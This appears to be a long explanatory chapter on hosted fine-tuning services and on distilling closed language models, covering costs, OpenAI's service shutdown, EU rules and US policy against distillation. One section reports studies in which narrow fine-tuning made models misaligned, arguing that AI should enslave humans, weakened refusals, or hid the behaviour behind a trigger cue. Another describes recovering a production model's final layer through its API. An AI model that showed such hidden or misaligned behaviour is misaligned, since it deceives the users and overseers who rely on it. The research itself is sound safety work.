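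If fine-tuning produced a complete new set of weights for every customer, few small firms could afford it. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier memory example needs 15 chips at one byte per parameter, so each custom version would also need 15 chips, even if the customer sent only a few hundred requests a day.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

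W' = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the *rank*. Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 16.

| Matrix | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| W, which stays fixed | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 |
| B, which training changes | 8,192 × 16 | 131,072 |
| A, which training changes | 16 × 8,192 | 131,072 |
| B and A together | | 262,144, or 0.39% of W |

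The product BA is the same size as W, so it can change every number in W, but only in coordinated ways. For an input x, the server computes Ax, which has just 16 numbers, and multiplies it by B, so the whole adjustment for x depends on those 16 numbers. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the custom version begins identical to the original and changes gradually.

The A and B matrices for all the adapted weight matrices make up an *adapter*. One base model can serve many customers because Wx and B(Ax) can be computed separately. The server loads W once and uses it for everyone's requests, then applies the accountancy firm's adapter to the firm's requests and a hospital's adapter to the hospital's. Hu and colleagues calculated that an adapter could shrink the file for a custom GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At those sizes, a hundred custom versions need about 354 gigabytes,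 including the shared base model, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred full copies.

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, may still give better results on very complex tasks, according to Google Cloud, but the resulting model costs more to train and serve. Most customers of a hosted service don't have a choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter. A closed developer would give away little by letting customers download the adapter, and customers would gain little, because it is useless without the base model.

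### A hosted job, step by step

OpenAI's workflow is a good guide to how these services operate, although the company is closing it. Before any training, the customer should set aside some examples to test whether the new version is better. The accountancy firm might collect 600 leases with correct answers, train on 500 and keep 100 for testing.

The firm then writes its 500 examples to a file in a standard format, one per line, and uploads it. OpenAI requires at least ten examples. The provider can screen the file for forbidden content before training begins.

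Next the firm chooses a base model and a method and starts the job. The provider's software runs through the data several times, and each complete pass is called an *epoch*. This takes minutes to hours. A sample job in OpenAI's documentation ran for ten epochs, trained on 1,700 tokens in total and finished in about 15 minutes.

More passes through the training examples can make a model worse, because it may start to memorise them instead of learning the pattern behind them. OpenAI therefore saves a *checkpoint*, a usable copy of the custom model, after each pass and keeps the last three. The customer can test all three and use the best.

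With only 100 test leases, the firm should draw conclusions cautiously. Suppose the original model gets 85 right and the custom version gets 93, the same percentages that OpenAI reported for Keeper Tax. If the two models were equally good and the test sets independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 14. Comparing the models on the individual leases where they disagree would give a more precise answer. The firm should also test ordinary questions outside the training task, because the custom version could have become more accurate on leases but less accurate elsewhere.

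When the job finishes, the firm receives a private model name, which it puts in its requests in place of the original's. It can't download the weights. The bill has two parts. For training, a common charge is

training cost = tokens in the file × epochs × price per token.

If each of the 500 leases takes 3,000 tokens and the software makes three passes over them, the firm pays for 4.5 million tokens. At an illustrative $25 per million, that costs $112.50, far less than the staff time needed to label the leases. The firm then pays for every request to the tuned model, sometimes at a higher rate than for the original model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* mention such a premium for some tuned models.

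### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. After fine-tuning on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about one in 20 to nearly one in three, and Llama 2's rose from almost zero to about one in six.

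Both models are now old, so these rates don't apply to current services. But the result showed that fine-tuning on a clean training file can still produce an unsafe model. Researchers have also shown that people can use fine-tuning to deliberately remove safeguards.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance,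 the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Models trained on secure code didn't show this broad misbehaviour. It also almost disappeared in a control experiment where the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a computer-security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't have caused the misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a trusting user bad code.

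The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them, so a provider that tested only refusals could have missed the problem. The effect also varied a lot between models. It was weaker in most of the open-weight models in the original study, while the version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

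*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and models with only half a billion parameters showed the effect. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 was enough to produce it, so a provider can't make fine-tuning safe by keeping adapters small.

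A later paper by the same group, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), examines why models don't learn just the narrow bad habit. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere, but only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave more generally, a solution that was more stable and fitted the examples more efficiently. This makes accidental misalignment more likely, because a customer with a careless dataset won't add that penalty.

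The damage seems easy to undo when someone notices it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found patterns in a model's activations that corresponded to different personas. The pattern for a "toxic" persona strongly predicted the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. A provider could monitor the same patterns during training, which an outsider with only API access couldn't do.

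Providers could also intervene before the problem appears. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that a fine-tuning service could apply to every job. One penalises the custom version for moving too far from the original, which reduces misalignment but can obstruct customers who legitimately want a large change. Another mixes well-behaved examples into the customer's data. This is inexpensive, although it adds tokens to each job, and the customer doesn't need to know how it works.

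*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) builds on the security-class experiment. The method adds explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The model is then less likely to learn the behaviour as its default, and shows less of it when the instruction is removed. Developers have to know what is wrong with the data to write the instruction, so the method helps with known flaws but does little against a harmful file that looks harmless.

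### What a provider can check

The provider controls every stage of a hosted job, and each one gives it a chance to catch problems.

| Stage | Possible checks | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Verify the customer; scan the uploaded examples | Data that looks harmless one example at a time |
| During training | Mix in safe examples; limit movement from the original; watch the activations | Problems outside the patterns the provider knows |
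| Before deployment | Test refusals and general behaviour | Rare failures, and failures the tests don't cover |
| In use | Filter requests and answers; review accounts | Bad advice or code that no filter treats as forbidden |

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it screened training data with its moderation service and a system based on GPT-4. Its later documentation also described testing fine-tuned models for safety and blocking those that failed.

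Rejecting a file for one flagged example would be as unfair as banning an account for one flagged request. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a clean file of 500 examples has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. The practical answer is to let a few flagged examples through, but this may matter more than letting through single requests, because training on an example affects every later answer.

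Tests before deployment are also limited by small numbers. If a custom version passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate on similar requests is below about 1%. The tests also cover only the conditions someone thought to include. Betley and colleagues trained one version that seemed normal unless the prompt contained a particular cue.

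Filters on live requests are probably the strongest safeguard, because they run outside the model and customers can't remove them by fine-tuning. But filters for weapons or self-harm won't detect that an accounting model has started to recommend reckless investments. The customer is better placed to find that sort of failure and has an obvious reason to look for it.

### How OpenAI is ending its service

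OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

OpenAI announced the wind-down on 7 May 2026 and that day stopped organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On 2 July, it extended the restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't create jobs after 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, three other base models and all their custom versions, so a model trained at the last moment may be usable for little more than a week.

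*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, said that fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, said that a few companies train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around them. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for that second group.

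The earlier arithmetic supports OpenAI's claim about cost, at least for customers who want fine-tuning only to shorten their prompts. The claim about demand is harder to judge. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that supervised tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. If customers couldn't fine-tune the newer models, that may be part of the reason their interest declined.

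The same customer asked whether the money spent on a custom GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, another customer said they had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because prompts and retrieval didn't produce a consistent personality. Someone else on that thread said general models weren't accurate enough for their profession. These few complaints describe the kind of task where prompting tends to fall short, but they don't show how many customers lose something they can't replace.

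Forum users also guessed at other motives. One thought OpenAI might return to fine-tuning once it had spare processors, and a customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suggested the company wanted to save money. Both guesses fit a company short of capacity, but the passages of OpenAI's email that Sawers quotes mention neither motive.

### The closed models that customers can still train

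Google, Amazon and Microsoft still offer fine-tuning of closed models, though generally not of the newest flagships.

| Service | Closed models | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised tuning generally available by 20 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku and several Amazon Nova models | On the list of tunable models in July 2026 |
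| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement tuning for approved customers, from May 2026 |

Google's offer is the most current. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 and opened supervised tuning for it on 20 November. Google Cloud also introduced a preview in September that lets customers set up reinforcement tuning of Gemini models without writing the whole job in code. Between October and late November, Google released four Gemini 4 models to cloud customers but announced no tuning for any of them in its release notes from that period.

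Providers can also schedule a model's shutdown before customers can tune its replacement. One customer wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that their business ran on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June 2026, and that they couldn't yet tune any Gemini 3 model. Fine-tuning for Gemini 3 became generally available on 19 October, but only for the smaller Flash models.

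Anthropic's models are much less open to customisation. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. Nearly two years later, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only Claude 3 Haiku among Anthropic's models, a small model from early 2024 available for fine-tuning in a single US region. No public service offers fine-tuning for Opus 5.5.

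Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models under its own terms, so some customers can do there what OpenAI no longer allows. In a May 2026 post, Microsoft listed reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as generally available but "gated", meaning customers need approval. For older models, Microsoft promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) to keep custom versions running after training ends, until March 2027 for GPT-4o and for an extra year for GPT-4.1. It said in the same post that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned GPT-4o models. This suggests a small group of heavy users, who may be easier to serve through sales staff than through a public web page.

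### Renting the training instead of the model

Customers who can accept an open-weight model have far more choice. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced tuning for models from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with no servers for the customer to manage. Bedrock offers reinforcement tuning for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that offers LoRA, full fine-tuning and training a small model on a larger one's outputs.

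Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives customers more control than most hosted services, where they upload a file and choose a few settings. With Tinker, customers write the training program on an ordinary computer and call a small set of functions, such as those that compute how the adapter should change for a batch of examples, apply that change, or sample answers from the current version. Thinking Machines runs the processors. Researchers can therefore try new training methods without owning the hardware, although Tinker trains LoRA adapters and not complete models.

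Customers can also download the adapters they train. Since the base model is public, they can move an adapter to another host that runs the same weights, so the custom version no longer depends on one company's retirement schedule. The customer who built characters on GPT-4.1 may find this worth some loss of quality. An academic group gains even more, because others can repeat its experiment years later.

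The usual disadvantage of downloads is that Tinker's operator can't filter the answers of a model that runs elsewhere, although it can refuse a customer or stop a job. The customer also has to do the safety testing that a closed provider might have done, and the studies of narrow training are a good reason to test well beyond the customer's own task.

### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

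The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

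Customers often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model. In that case, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A company that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own modification and the data it added, though heavier duties apply if the resulting model has systemic risk.

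Almost no fine-tuning customer comes close. A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the accountancy firm's 4.5 million tokens and an illustrative model with 70 billion parameters, this gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly two million times higher. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and don't bind the courts, but a court would have to lower the threshold drastically for it to cover an ordinary customer.

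The Act has a separate rule, which doesn't depend on compute, for finished AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. If the firm fine-tuned the same model to rank job applicants and sold the result under its own name, it could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider after a training job that cost about $100.

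## Limiting the copying of capability through outputs

Even when a fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, customers receive its outputs, and a customer who keeps enough of them can use them to train another model. In this process, called *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" and acquires some of its abilities. The customer then has weights that the teacher's developer can't take back. Shevlane's reproduction controls are meant to prevent this, but they are harder to apply to outputs than to weights because the developer sells the outputs.

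### From rented answers to owned weights

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the hosted model. Suppose the accountancy firm has already paid $6,000 to run 20,000 lease tasks on Opus 5.5, at 30 cents each, and has kept the answers. If it removes the wrong ones and trains a small open-weight model on the rest, it will have a model that can read leases even if Anthropic withdraws Opus. The small model probably won't have learned much else from Opus.

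The hosted model can also act as the judge in reinforcement learning by scoring the student's attempts at each task. A score contains less information than a full answer, but it corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. This takes many requests, since eight attempts at each of 50,000 tasks need 400,000 scores. A hosted model can also clean and rank existing training data. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe this work as otherwise expensive and labour-intensive.

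Training works better still if the teacher reveals the probability it assigns to each token of the student's attempt. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on a student with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 55% to 68% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. Learning from a larger Qwen model's probabilities raised the score to 74% in 1,800 hours. Alibaba had access to these probabilities because it owned both models. Customers of closed models rarely get such detailed probabilities, and this result helps explain why developers withhold them.

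The same training procedure can be allowed or forbidden, depending on whose outputs it uses. Neither case is the same as stealing weights.

| | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted distillation | A student with some of the teacher's abilities | A base model, compute and good prompts | The licence or contract allows it |
| Distillation barred by contract | The same | The same | Breach of contract; false identities may break other laws |
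| Theft of weights | The model itself | Machines to run it | Potentially a crime, such as trade-secret theft |

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Wildeford and Bearman note that OpenAI and Google Cloud offer customers official ways to distil. DeepSeek's licence for its open-weight model R1 explicitly lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs. By contrast, OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, according to the same report.

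Some attacks fall between distillation and theft. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in the 2024 paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they could recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack didn't recover the other layers, which hold most of what a model has learned.

### What students learn from their teachers

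Early experiments suggested that distillation copied a model's style much better than its ability. For the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But in tests of knowledge and skill, the models improved little on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

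On one set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training on a broad mixture of conversations. Training it instead on about 6,000 synthetic examples that resembled the test raised its score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The researchers concluded that imitation could transfer a narrow skill, but that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data.

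Results improved when developers began training student models on a teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from its R1 model. *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, used only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google Gemini model. Both projects trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family.

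| Teacher | Examples | Test | Without distillation | Student | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | 47% | 73% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 27% | 57% | 60% |

The "without distillation" column uses a different baseline for each project. For s1, it gives the model's score before the extra training. For DeepSeek, it gives the score of the same base model after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. So distillation improved on the original model in s1 and outperformed reinforcement learning, a serious alternative, in DeepSeek's project.

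Part of s1's score, which seems almost too high for 1,000 training examples, came from making the student reason for longer when it would otherwise have stopped. Without that, it scored 50%. AIME also has so few questions that s1 and its teacher differed by only one. Still, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the number. Training on the full collection of 59,000 examples gave 53%, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 37%.

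A likely explanation is that the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. This would also fit the 2023 findings. Distillation can bring out an ability the student nearly has, but it is a slow way to supply knowledge the student lacks. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts*, a 2025 study by Guha, Marten and colleagues, built a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples and found that the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks.

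Companies and universities have since applied distillation to more practical work. The Straits Times describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model. By February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to organise such teams. The smaller model was learning to divide up a programming problem, which is closer to commercial work than solving contest mathematics.

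High scores in one subject don't show that a student model can replace its teacher. A flagship model has to handle thousands of kinds of request and recover from its own mistakes during long tasks, and the mathematics tests measure very little of this.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

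According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's requests covered a wider range, including data analysis and computer vision. In its much smaller campaign, DeepSeek used Claude partly as a judge for reinforcement learning.

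Anthropic made the attribution itself and says it has high confidence in it, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It also says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But the announcement contains no logs that outsiders could check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

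The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. China's embassy in Washington denied the wider US accusations and said Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports. DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge in 2025, when it told reviewers for *Nature* that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Moonshot has since attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes to the architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

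Even if Anthropic identified every account correctly, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the accused models gained. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against the companies, call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed". They say a lab has to fit the new data into its existing training, and the model doesn't always improve. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms.

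DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples s1 used, so they could have taught a model a useful skill. But they are less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and could hardly account for a whole flagship model. At an assumed 2,000 output tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Such data is far more likely to shape a model's final training than to provide its general knowledge.

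Anthropic made larger claims in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This time it accused seven Chinese labs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million over the same period to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

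These totals are hard to compare with earlier ones. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware. The September report gives over five times as many exchanges but mentions only about 3,500 accounts. The periods differ and Anthropic may have been describing separate campaigns, but outsiders cannot reconcile the figures.

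Anthropic also claims that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told those customers. If the claim is true, Moonshot sent private material from people who had chosen its service to another company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* says the relayed traffic included Chinese police records and working passwords for a Russian government database.

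### The price of 16 million exchanges

The output fees for a distillation campaign are

cost = exchanges × output tokens per exchange × price per million tokens / 1,000,000.

The table assumes 2,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million, which is between the current prices of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Output tokens | Output fees |
|---|---|---|---|
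| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| February total, as announced | 16 million | 32 billion | $480,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 302 billion | $4.5 million |

The February total is about a thousandth of the cost of the illustrative $500 million training run in the first section. Wildeford and Bearman cite $18 billion as the amount OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent on computing for research and development since 2024.

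It would be a mistake to conclude that $480,000 buys a copy of a $500 million model. The sum omits several other costs:

- Input tokens would add $96,000 if each request contained 2,000 of them at $3 per million. Coding agents read much more, and at 50,000 tokens a request the input would cost $2.4 million before any caching discount.
- Resellers may charge more than the official price, while batch discounts or free credits would lower it.
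- Staff have to write useful prompts, remove bad answers and run experiments that fail.
- The student needs its own training, including any reinforcement learning.
- Someone has to pay for the base model.

The base model is usually the largest of these costs. Suppose the student uses 30 billion parameters for each token, and a rented chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. By the formula in the previous section, training it for one pass through the 32 billion distilled tokens takes about 4,000 chip-hours and costs $12,000. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $5.6 million. A lab that starts with an open-weight model avoids that expense, so combining open weights with hosted outputs makes possessing the capability much cheaper than either would alone.

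The model being copied also keeps improving, so a distiller who wants to stay close to the frontier has to collect new data from each generation. This may be why MiniMax, according to Anthropic, switched so quickly to a new model. A developer can therefore limit the damage from data already taken by blocking further collection.

### Defences and the customers who pay for them

Contract terms are the cheapest defence. They work well against companies that want to keep their accounts and have assets a court can reach, but badly against a foreign company that never signed up under its own name. They also bind only the customer, so someone who buys transcripts from a third party may never have agreed to them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the resellers that make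 large copying campaigns possible, since the resellers may be within legal reach even when the labs behind the campaigns aren't.

Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary, which withholds the material that made R1 and s1 such effective sources of examples, though a student model can still learn from the final answers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking" in October, which stops users from editing a conversation's history.

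Hidden reasoning also hinders people who have no interest in distillation. Customers can't read it to find out where an answer went wrong, and safety researchers can't check whether it matches the model's conclusion. Fixed conversation histories also prevent researchers from running a common experiment, changing an earlier turn to see how the model responds.

Developers could make a model's output less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling*, by Savani, Trockman and colleagues in 2025, describes adjusting how a model chooses tokens so that training another model on its reasoning makes that model perform worse, while the original model's answers remain mostly correct. Stronger protection reduces the original model's accuracy, so every paying customer would get a slightly worse model.

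Traffic analysis means looking for distillation in the pattern of requests. A single prompt for a data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic says that tens of thousands of variations on it across hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a campaign. Accounts have to be examined together because a volume limit low enough to catch the average account in a campaign would cut off the accountancy firm first. The February total works out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, while the firm sends 6,000 a month.

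Honest work can produce similar patterns. A researcher who tests a model for bias may send 50,000 slightly different versions of one question, and a company that sorts customer complaints sends nearly identical prompts all day. As with flagged requests, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 100 of a developer's 10,000 heaviest accounts are distilling, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 distillers and 198 honest customers. The developer should therefore ask flagged customers about their use before cutting off their service.

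Wildeford and Bearman recommend light identity checks for API customers, particularly the heaviest users. This seems proportionate, because an organisation that spends thousands of dollars a month can usually prove who it is. Anthropic has also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most. Academics and small firms use these routes to get credits and special access, so the people with the least compute face more of the paperwork.

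Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. This can spread mistakes, as coordinated bans among intermediaries can, and staff at a company that receives the indicators may know nothing about the original evidence. A shared record would be fairer if it included the reason for the suspicion, an expiry date and the result of any appeal.

By November there was some evidence that the defences were working. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to one anonymous source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot reportedly began using Google's and Meta's models as it became harder to get data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's,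 according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

These reports suggest that distillation had contributed something, since blocking a useless source of data wouldn't delay a release. But they rest on unnamed sources, and Z.AI was also short of computing power. The reports also show the limits of a defence that only some developers adopt, since a determined distiller can turn to a less protected teacher. If that teacher is nearly as good, the defended companies gain little.

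### NSTM-4 and the measures that followed

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with US developers and exploring ways to hold those responsible accountable, The Next Web reports.

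NSTM-4 named no companies, as Defense One (2026) points out, and imposed no penalties. It also stated that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times. This is more cautious than what an official later told Reuters, that distillation was the main reason for China's progress.

Congress had begun work on penalties a little earlier. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department then instructed diplomats by cable to raise the subject with other governments. In July, Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators, who called distillation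 a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Such claims had previously come mainly from the models' developers. The advisory covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude.

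Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that sanctions and the *Entity List*, which restricts exports to the companies on it, were "on the table". By mid-October, the government had not added any company to the list for distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Z.AI was already on the list, but the Commerce Department had added it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation.

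Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the US government should escalate its response in stages. It would first add the companies responsible to the Entity List, then use emergency economic powers to restrict their access to cloud computing and penalise the people involved, and cut the companies off from the US financial system only if they continued. The article argues that AI developers' own defences can't deter a lab that expects to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that treating model outputs as trade secrets would raise a novel legal question.

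The most forceful recent measure restricts computing power rather than outputs. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

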